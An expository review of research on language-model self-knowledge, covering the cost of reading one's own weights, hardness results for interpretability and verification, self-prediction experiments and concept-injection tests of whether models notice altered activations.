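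Standard language models compute with their weights but don't receive them as input. They can't have learned their weights from their training text either, because the final values don't exist until training ends. Engineers could provide the weights as input, but the model would still have to work out what the numbers mean.

### Seventy billion tokens

The obvious way to show a language model a set of weights is to put them in the prompt. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) measured how many tokens this takes with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. A small network of 13,586 weights, of a kind trained to play Atari games, took 62,900 tokens at three decimals per weight, or 4.63 tokens per weight. Writing the weights as whole numbers, such as 125 for 0.125, and stating once that all values are in thousandths reduced this to 2.63 tokens per weight. Rounding to hundredths saved almost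 nothing more.

A model with 27 billion weights would take about 70 billion tokens to print, at 2.6 tokens per weight. Leading models typically have a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, which would hold about 385,000 weights, or one in every 70,000. Reading the whole printout once would cost about $280,000 at the price Kundu paid, $4 per million tokens. Using a larger model doesn't help with self-inspection, because it also has more weights to print.

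A model could instead get its weights as a file and analyse them with code, which is how Kundu handled networks with millions of weights. Code can multiply matrices and print a short summary, so the file doesn't have to fit in the context window. The model then has to choose which calculations are worth doing and interpret the results. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning a model can do before it has to write something down. The models in *Weight Oracles*, which take another network's weights as input, also had a limited ability to chain operations.

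A language model cannot feasibly work through its own forward pass in writing. A model with 27 billion weights does roughly 27 billion multiplications to produce one token. Even if it could write down each multiplication in a single token, it would have to write about 27 billion tokens to work out one token of output.

### Problems that are hard for every reader

Even if the weights fitted in the prompt, finding out what they do could take too long. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where one can check a proposed solution efficiently. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient method (P ≠ NP), but the question is still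 open, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in simple feedforward networks. One problem is to find a small set of units that, with all other units switched off, gives the same output as the full network on one input. Checking a proposed set only takes a run of the network, but finding one is harder. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 units, but for the 2,048 hidden units in one feedforward layer of the original transformer, the number of subsets has 617 digits.

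Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no method can solve them efficiently for every network. They remain hard even for shallow networks, and many are hard to solve even approximately. The researchers also found a gap in difficulty between explaining a network's behaviour on known inputs and explaining it on all possible inputs. They think this gap helps explain why some circuits look right in experiments but don't match the network in general.

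Less ambitious problems can be easy. Suppose one switches off units one at a time until the behaviour breaks. The units that were still on just before the break are enough to produce the behaviour, and the last unit switched off is essential to that set. Adolfi and colleagues call such a set a quasi-minimal circuit. It may include many units that aren't needed, so it may not be the smallest circuit, but finding it takes at most one test per unit.

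Verification means checking that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in some range, for example that a medical network never recommends a dangerous dose. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The "co" means that a "no" answer is easy to check, since a single dangerous recommendation shows that the network fails. Here too, no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

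Every ReLU unit is either on or off, and the output is a linear function of the input as long as no unit switches. One slow way to verify the network is therefore to check each pattern of on and off units separately. The toy network with two inputs and two hidden units has four patterns, but a network with ten inputs and a single layer of 100 hidden units can have about 19 trillion.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) showed that this brute-force approach is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, and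 the hypothesis is that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm still takes more than polynomial time to solve 3-SAT, but the exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n / √(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with a refutation by an internal Claude model. Both refutations have computer-checked proofs.

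The argument that brute force is essentially optimal for verification therefore no longer holds, although its conclusion may still be true. The NP-hardness and coNP-hardness results are unaffected. Some results by Froese and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues rest on a separate assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, it means that certain problems remain hard even if one feature of them, such as a network's number of inputs, is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removes one reason to believe the assumption but doesn't disprove it.

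None of this makes verification faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

All these hardness results describe the worst case. 3-SAT is NP-hard, yet programs solve many large practical instances of it, and trained networks may also be easier to analyse than the hardest networks. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can be hidden from any efficient reader. A network reading its own weights faces the same difficulties as any other reader, unless training happened to store the answer in it.

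### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to argue that self-description matters for self-improvement as well as self-knowledge. They propose an "introspection threshold", below which AI systems can't keep improving themselves without outside help. The idea comes from von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain complexity could only build machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build more complex ones.

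Zhang and colleagues model a self-improving system as a program that reads its own text, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes a modified successor. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. The researchers prove that a series of these programs can reach any program. In the proof, however, the program counts through all possible texts until it reaches the target, and accepts every change on the way. This would take far too long to be useful, and none of the steps has to be an improvement.

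They also prove that a system that can rewrite any part of itself must contain a description of itself and a mechanism for reading it. A system that can output its whole text with any part changed can also output it with nothing changed. Since it can't contain a literal copy of itself, it must construct its text from a description, as a quine does. This seems right, but the proof assumes that the system can output its whole text, which is already most of the conclusion. They also don't show that a system must be able to rewrite all of itself to keep improving, and it might improve a lot by changing only some parts.

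The proof also assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, but Fan and colleagues gave a language model its own weights to edit. Zhang and colleagues recognise that a system could be given its code, but say that it would still depend on outside support. That is true, but so does a quine, which needs an interpreter to run it. Zhang and colleagues accept that one has to choose where the system ends and its environment begins, and the threshold depends on that choice.

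Zhang and colleagues argue that a language model could only describe its weights approximately, because weights are numbers rather than symbols, and that the errors would build up. But computers store each weight as a fixed string of bits and can copy it as exactly as text. The argument from size is much stronger, since a large model's weights are far too long for its context window. Zhang and colleagues also find no established evidence that deployed models can access or control their own weights.

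The threshold remains a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues have no numerical measure of how close a system is to it, and their theorems don't guarantee that a system will get better at anything after crossing it.

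## Prediction tests: does a model know itself better than an outside observer does?

A network that can't read its weights may still be able to predict its own behaviour. Researchers can easily test this by asking a model what it would do in some situation, then putting it in that situation. But a correct prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge by itself. If a model predicts that it will continue "Romeo and" with "Juliet", the prediction may be based only on how people usually continue the phrase. Researchers therefore have an outside observer, usually a second model, predict the same behaviour, and check whether the first model's predictions are more accurate.

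### Predicting the second letter

Binder, Chua and colleagues devised the best-known version of this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned two models, M1 and an observer, M2, on the same number and mix of questions about M1's behaviour, with the correct answers. Both models then predicted what M1 would do on new tasks. If M1 had only these examples to learn from, M2 should do just as well, or better if it is the more capable model. If M1 does better, that suggests it has a source of information about itself that M2 lacks.

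A typical question quotes the prompt "Near the summits of Mount" and asks for the second character of the response the model would give. If the model would respond "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The question has to be about a property of the response, because a model asked for the response itself could ignore the framing and just continue the text. Other questions asked whether the model would continue a number sequence with an even number, or choose the option that makes more money. The researchers got the correct answers by giving M1 the bare prompt in a separate conversation. M1 had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

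Before fine-tuning, the models predicted themselves about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself on new tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, a less capable open model from Meta, reached 48.5% on itself, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't come from one of them being the better predictor in general. GPT-4 also had an advantage, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points. More examples would probably not have helped GPT-4o predict Llama, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 of them.

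The models also learned to estimate how likely each answer was, although the training examples contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. After training on itself, Llama predicted such percentages with an average error of 8.7 points, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for cross-prediction, where one model predicts another.

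In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 ordinary responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about what the model would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. Its training in self-prediction was based only on the old behaviour, so a model relying on that training should have favoured the old answers.

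The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. The earlier layers would compute the response ("Fuji") and the later layers its second letter, within a single forward pass. This would explain why the models failed on longer responses, which a single forward pass cannot produce. They could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. GPT-4o could not even predict the third word of its response.

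M1 also lost its advantage when predicting whether it would give in to a user's hint or to a follow-up like "Are you sure?", which is more useful to know in practice. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The training also did not clearly help on most other tests of self-knowledge or make models better at coordinating with copies of themselves.

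### Comparing near-twins

M1 may predict itself better because no other model behaves as much like M1. If GPT-4o and Llama have different habits, and each predicts both models' behavior by assuming they would respond as it does, each will be right more often about itself.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed their study, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, to address this objection. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without extra training. Some had little in common, while others were nearly identical, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting weights.

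The researchers also needed a kind of knowledge they could measure directly, and chose grammar. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so one can calculate whether "The keys are here" is more probable than "The keys is here", and by how much. If it is 20 times as probable, the difference between the log probabilities is ln 20, or about 3. One can also ask the model which sentence is better English and calculate how strongly it favours one answer. Over many pairs of sentences, the correlation between these two measures shows how closely the model's answers follow its own probabilities.

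They then correlated each model's answers with every other model's probabilities. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a near-twin. On 294 pairs of sentences that divided the models, a model's answers matched the probabilities of near-twins and other models from the same family about as well as its own, and those of unrelated models only slightly worse. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, being the same model didn't improve the match. Even within one model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. Both the answers and the probabilities usually favored the grammatical sentence, so the models could do the task, but the two measures seem to draw on partly different knowledge.

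The researchers also had the models choose the next word in a text, which is closer to what language models normally do. The models got two candidates for each choice, in four kinds of text: Wikipedia passages, news passages, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. On ordinary text, a model's answers and probabilities could agree simply because both are correct. The nonsense helps rule this out because it has no right answer. The result was the same for all four kinds of text, and also for the largest models alone.

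This is good evidence that models don't consult their own probabilities when they answer such questions without special training. But prompts like "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" are about English, not the model, so a model that could consult its probabilities might not do so here. The researchers also note that larger, closed models might do better.

### Guessing the temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's example of introspection was a single case in which Gemini wrote a plain sentence about elephants and correctly inferred that its temperature was low. Song and colleagues (the same three researchers, with Harvey Lederman) tested how well this result generalizes. They asked two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" one, or one of no specified type about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They varied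 the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and each time asked the model to judge whether the temperature was high or low.

The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the temperature was. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for imaginary animals than for elephants. They were judging how creative the sentence was, which depended more on the instructions than on the temperature.

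The researchers then took sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5 and compared three ways of judging the temperature. In self-reflection, the model judged its own temperature right after writing the sentence. In within-model prediction, the same model judged it from the sentence and the instruction in a fresh conversation. In across-model prediction, a different model was given the sentence and the instruction. Self-reflection was no more accurate than across-model prediction, and neither was better than guessing.

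This refutes the idea that the models had private knowledge of their temperature, but it would have been strange if they had, because a program applies the temperature to the model's scores after the last layer has finished. Temperature affects later forward passes only through the choice of words, which anyone can read. A model could fail this test completely and still report on states inside the forward pass.

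### Answering or handing over

All of these tests ask a model about itself in words, and it may answer with whatever people tend to write about themselves. Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects questions, so they watch whether an animal declines a difficult trial. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this method for language models as the Delegate Game. The model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then gets similar hard questions and chooses whether to answer each one or hand it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. If it can tell when it is unsure, it should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

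Ackerman had put the same questions to each model beforehand, so he knew which ones it got right. Most models tended to hand over the ones they had got wrong. He controlled for signs of difficulty that anyone could see, such as a question's topic and length, and for some models he also controlled for their own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After these controls, the correlation between handing over a question and having got it wrong was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced wrong answers with a measure of uncertainty, which was how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the options. Newer models generally did better, and the newest in the study were from August 2025.

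Visible signs of difficulty often influenced whether a model handed a question to its teammate as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and the models sometimes misread those signs. Several were more likely to hand over questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them. Some models, especially OpenAI's, hardly ever handed anything over, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better teammate would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

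Ackerman's Second Chance Game is closer to Binder's test. The researcher shows the model a question it has answered before, tells it that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different one without revealing that answer. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have said. Some models did change their answers more often than when told that the first answer had been "lost in transmission", but at most half as often as they should have. A model could also change its answer more often without working out its first one, by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Only three models, all from OpenAI, changed their answers more often on both sets of questions in a way these strategies didn't explain.

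In the Delegate Game, the model could be using a state of the same forward pass in which it decides, which is more like reading activations than predicting a separate conversation is. But the game has no M2, so it doesn't show that the model knows its limits better than an outsider would. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) makes that comparison by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. For this task, being good at the subject helped more than being the model that had answered.

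### Tests from 2026

Newer experiments have not settled the matter. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated Binder's comparison with odd behaviours from real conversations. The task is to predict which changes to a prompt would change the behaviour. For example, when Google's Gemma explained a function called randomNum(10, 2), it gave the range of results as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake once in 30 attempts.

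The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on almost 24,000 such predictions about themselves, and trained another copy of each on the same number of predictions about the other model. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. All four trained copies matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the conversations, without special training. Belinda Li and colleagues had found an advantage with the same two models, but on the narrower question of whether a planted hint had changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may first have to learn its general habits from the examples, which takes longer on a more varied task, before any private information can help.

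Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a stronger version of Binder's second result. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change without a certain cue, such as a hint. The training answers were based on the model's behaviour before this training. Training then changed that behaviour slightly, so some of the answers became out of date. Where the old and new answers disagreed, the trained model's prediction usually matched its new behaviour (79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral verdicts on Reddit posts and 63% for refusals). Its predictions still matched its own behaviour best even when all the training answers came from Llama and agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time.

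The effect depended on a penalty that kept the model's behaviour from drifting far during training. Without the penalty, the predictions fitted the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Guo and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts, and swaps that changed the model's answer tended to change its prediction about that answer too. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model predicts its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it, much as in Binder's idea of self-simulation.

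Explanations can serve as predictions too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their behaviour and measured how much the explanations helped other models predict it. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. For some models, this advantage might have come from their private written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, had the advantage too. The objection about similarity also applies here, since all the outside explanations came from models in different families.

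In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside observer predicted models' behaviour better than the models did. The models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. With only an abstract description of the behaviour, their predictions barely correlated with the truth (0.04). A record of their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but the outside observer, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records.

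### Why the results differ

Training explains part of the disagreement. Binder and colleagues' models could barely predict themselves before they were trained to, so a model may have the ability but not use it until it is trained. Song, Mahowald and Hu gave their models no such training. But training can't explain all of the disagreement, because Karvonen and colleagues trained their models at length and found no evidence that a model predicts itself better than an outside observer does.

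The length of the response may matter as much. If models predict themselves by simulation, they should have an advantage only when the response is short enough to work out in one forward pass. Binder and colleagues found the advantage on responses about one word long. Guo and colleagues found the weakest effect for refusals, where the response was free text, and most of the behaviours Karvonen and colleagues studied were features of long responses. Confirming this explanation would require an experiment that varied only the length.

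The result also depends on which model is the outside observer. Models trained on much the same text share many habits, so they predict one another well, which leaves less room for an advantage. An exact copy of M1 on another computer would predict M1 as well as M1 does, because it would do the same calculation on the same question, even though it has no access to anything inside M1. M1 has no such access either, because the prediction and the behaviour come from separate runs, and the activations from one are gone by the time of the other. M1's advantage over GPT-4o is that it makes its predictions with the same weights that produce the behaviour.

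That is still a real advantage. Singh and colleagues accept that nobody could recover a simulated response from the prompt alone. But the advantage has little practical value, because anyone who can ask M1 for a prediction can also give it the prompt and see what it does, with about the same effort. Lindsey concludes from these studies that the abstractions models have learned let them model themselves better than they model others, but that this doesn't demonstrate any awareness of how they process information.

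### Why good predictions don't reveal weights

A model that simulates its response uses its weights without reading them, as in any other forward pass. Even perfect predictions wouldn't show that it can report its weights, because of permutation symmetry. Reordering the hidden units in a feedforward layer doesn't change the model's answers, including its answers about itself. All the reordered versions would therefore get the same score on any prediction test, and they would all give the same answer when asked for the first weight in that layer. If the layer has 2,048 hidden units whose first weights all differ, that answer can be right for at most one in every 2,048 versions.

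## Intervention tests: can a model notice changes to its activations?

Prediction tests compare two separate runs, so they can't show whether a model has access to its activations. To grade a model's answers about its activations in the current run, researchers need to know what those activations represent. They therefore alter the activations, so they know what a correct report would mention.

### How concept injection works

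Lindsey made his vector for "all caps" from a specially written pair of prompts, but for systematic tests he used a method that works for any word. To get a vector for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations in one layer just before its reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The result mostly captures what distinguishes bread from other topics. He made vectors for 50 randomly chosen words this way.

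In a new conversation, he multiplied the vector by a number, the injection strength, and added the result to the residual stream in the same layer. A real stream has thousands of activations, but if it had only two, (3, 1), and the vector were (0.5, −1), an injection at strength 2 would change them to (4, −1). Later layers receive only this sum, not the original activations. The injection began just before the question and continued for every token of the model's reply.

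Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it and does so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The other trials were controls, in which Lindsey injected nothing. A model that always answers yes would be right on every injection trial, so its answers are evidence of detection only if it answers no on the controls. The false alarm rate is the share of control trials on which the model claims to detect a thought.

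Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, answered yes, named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The order matters because the injection continues while the model writes. In one reply under the "amphitheaters" vector, the model denied having an injected thought, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. It could have inferred this from its own text, as Gemini did with its temperature.

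### How often Claude noticed

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The other models succeeded less often, and the more capable of them weren't consistently better. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that makes them assistants (post-training), gave many false alarms. None of them named the right concept more often than it gave a false alarm.

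Injection worked best about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1's layers. In later layers, it sometimes made the model mention the concept without noticing anything unusual. Strengths of 2 and 4 gave the most successes. The model usually failed to report weaker injections, and stronger ones made it write about the concept instead of answering the question, as in "fruits and vegetables are good for me." In one case between these two failures, the model was injected with the "ocean" vector and denied having an injected thought, but added that the ocean remained calm.

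Opus 4.1 noticed abstract concepts such as justice and betrayal most often. It noticed random vectors much less often, detecting only 9 out of 100 even when Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

An injection might produce a correct report without the model detecting its own state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem causal bypassing. The intervention changes the internal state and also causes the report, but by a route that doesn't pass through that state. This could easily happen when the model is asked to name the concept, since a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any reply. Morris and Plunkett, like Lindsey, therefore consider the yes-or-no question a better test.

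The vector could still push the model towards "yes" in general. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it didn't answer yes any more often. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and lead it to claim that it detects a thought because that lets it bring bread up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%.

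Other models don't pass these checks so easily. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injection made small models answer yes more often whatever the question was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with control questions that more closely resembled the original prompt. At many layers, injection made Qwen claim that another model had received an injected thought about as often as it claimed this about itself. At the other layers, in one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it made either of these claims, so a bias toward answering yes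 explains some of those reports but probably not all.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts and scored whether a model detected an injection separately from whether it named the concept. Excluding incoherent replies, the detection rates at the models' best layers were 53.9% for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Neither gave a false alarm in its control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

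When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses had no apparent connection to the injected concepts and were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words. This suggests that the models detected a change in their activations without identifying the concept, then guessed a typical noun.

The timing fits this account. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and correct ones came after about 43 words for injections in layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald ended the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it almost as often but mentioned the concept much less, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. The continuing injection seems to push the model towards the right word while it writes, so many correct identifications would be cases of causal bypassing. If so,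 Lindsey's 20% combines some detection with some naming that doesn't involve reading the injected state.

### The circuit behind the answer

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how an injection leads Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, to answer "yes". They injected 500 concepts in layer 37 and studied the later feedforward layers with a tool that rewrites each layer's computation in terms of many separate features.

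Macar and colleagues found that the model answers no by default. A set of features in later layers, which they call gates, promotes that answer. The most important gate, in layer 45, is most active without an injection and becomes less active as an injection gets stronger. Hundreds of thousands of features in the layers just after the injection, which they call evidence carriers, suppress the gates. Each responds to changes in a particular direction. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to the "granite" vector, while others relate to interjections and abrupt changes in a text. Each has only a small effect, but together they can suppress the gates enough for the model to answer yes.

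Macar and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they kept the injection but reset the gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. When they switched off the evidence carriers, the main gate became about twice as active. Naming the concept depended mostly on other components in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

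The gates develop during post-training. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, with or without an injection. OLMo 3.1 32B's developers have published versions of the model from several stages of training. False alarms were still common after it had learned to imitate example answers, but fell almost to zero after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. Training pairs from any subject area reduced false alarms somewhat, so the ability to tell runs with an injection from runs without one appears to be a by-product of learning from comparisons.

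Post-training may also suppress reports. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector to encourage correct reports. Adding it to the activations at all times raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside its training, with no false alarms. Low detection rates in ordinary tests may therefore be partly due to models being trained to deny internal states.

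This circuit is more elaborate than Singh and colleagues' hypothetical program that reports any unusually large activations, since it responds to many different directions. But it could still simply detect anything unusual, whether or not someone has interfered with the activations.

### Strange activations or a strange prompt

Singh and colleagues tested this by adding a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. They left the activations alone and instead told the model, in text placed before the question, that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that can recognise interference with its activations should not mistake this text for an injection.

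When given only two possible answers, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama performed close to chance and chose the injection answer too often, while Qwen mostly reported no manipulation. Gemma-3-27B also passed the original test but failed the three-answer version.

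Lindsey found some evidence that Claude can distinguish injected concepts from text. He injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the thought. All the models did better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. But causal bypassing could explain how they named the thought, and the test didn't require them to judge whether an unusual concept had come from the prompt or from an injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat their own test on Claude, because only Anthropic can alter its activations. They think a model could probably be trained to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

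### Finding the altered sentence

Hahami and colleagues avoided the yes-bias by giving a model ten numbered sentences, injecting a concept while it read one of them, and asking which sentence it was. Only the injection's position changed across the ten trials in each set, so the wording of the sentences couldn't reveal the answer. Llama-3.1-8B was right 88% of the time with an injection in an early layer, compared with 10% for guessing.

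Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how hard this is using a version with nine sentences. They tested OLMo 3 32B at different stages of its training on text. They always injected the vector after the first block and made it four times as long as a typical activation vector. They recorded the model's answer on each trial and trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the position where the model would answer.

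| Stage of OLMo 3 32B | Probe correct | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the probe could already read the location easily from the activations, while the model did no better than chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the probe learned from 288 labelled trials and the model received no examples. The released model's score also depended heavily on which block received the injection. With an injection of the same strength in the seventh block, the model scored 37.7% and the probe scored 83.1%.

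Before any training, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time. In a separate experiment, Rubin and colleagues filled three networks with random weights and left out the question. With an injection eight times as long as a typical activation vector, a probe located the altered sentence 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Without an injection, it was right about 11% of the time. The signal travels through attention, which links tokens even in an untrained network. It disappeared when the researchers blocked attention from the altered sentence to later tokens.

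A disturbance this large leaves traces almost everywhere, so a model doesn't need much access to its own workings to find it. The model still has to learn to use those traces to answer the question, and OLMo learned this just from predicting text. This may be consistent with Macar and colleagues' finding that detection requires post-training, because the tasks differ. Picking the strangest of nine sentences only requires comparing them, while answering yes or no also requires a threshold for strangeness, which post-training may supply.

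In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a model's activations with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, or Gaussian noise, which adds random numbers to them. The model was given two copies of a sentence and had to pick the one whose activations had been altered. Neither disturbance represents a concept, so the model can't succeed by looking for a topic that doesn't belong.

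A model might identify the altered copy by noticing that its words seem less probable than they should. But when the researchers altered the second copy, most models still assigned it a higher probability than the first, presumably because repeated text is easy to predict. Picking the less probable copy would often have been wrong. Fornasiere and colleagues speculate that models may instead detect how far their activations are from those they would normally have at that layer and token.

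### Signals that never reach the answer

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and found no ability to notice interventions in any of them. Ferrara altered each model's activations as it processed questions from standard benchmarks, then asked it whether its computation had changed. For comparison, he asked the same thing in sham runs, in which he altered nothing. He also used random disturbances, matched where possible to the intervention's effect on the model's output, to check whether any success came from noticing disruption in general.

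He scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model's answer points more strongly to a change in a randomly chosen altered run than in a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5. The pooled score was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any real advantage below 0.15 percentage points. That estimate comes from the 11,216 pairs of runs in a larger test of two of the models, so there is less evidence on the other six.

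In those two models, a linear probe at the site of the intervention could still tell altered runs from sham runs, with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, and in later layers it made no mistakes on new examples. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer in every run that Ferrara could score but stated lower confidence in it after an intervention. Its confidence alone distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

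Ferrara then fine-tuned this Qwen model with an adapter to report such interventions. On directions it had not been trained on, it identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Macar and colleagues describe a similar result by Rivera and Africa, whose adapters let models detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of the concepts, also with no false alarms. Hahami and colleagues later trained small models to find the altered sentence, a method they call introspection fine-tuning, which also improved accuracy.

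Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. His result is less surprising given that a probe also finds traces of a disturbance in the random networks, which cannot introspect. A decodable signal shows that there is information training can use. As Singh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning may then give the model a new mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity it already had.

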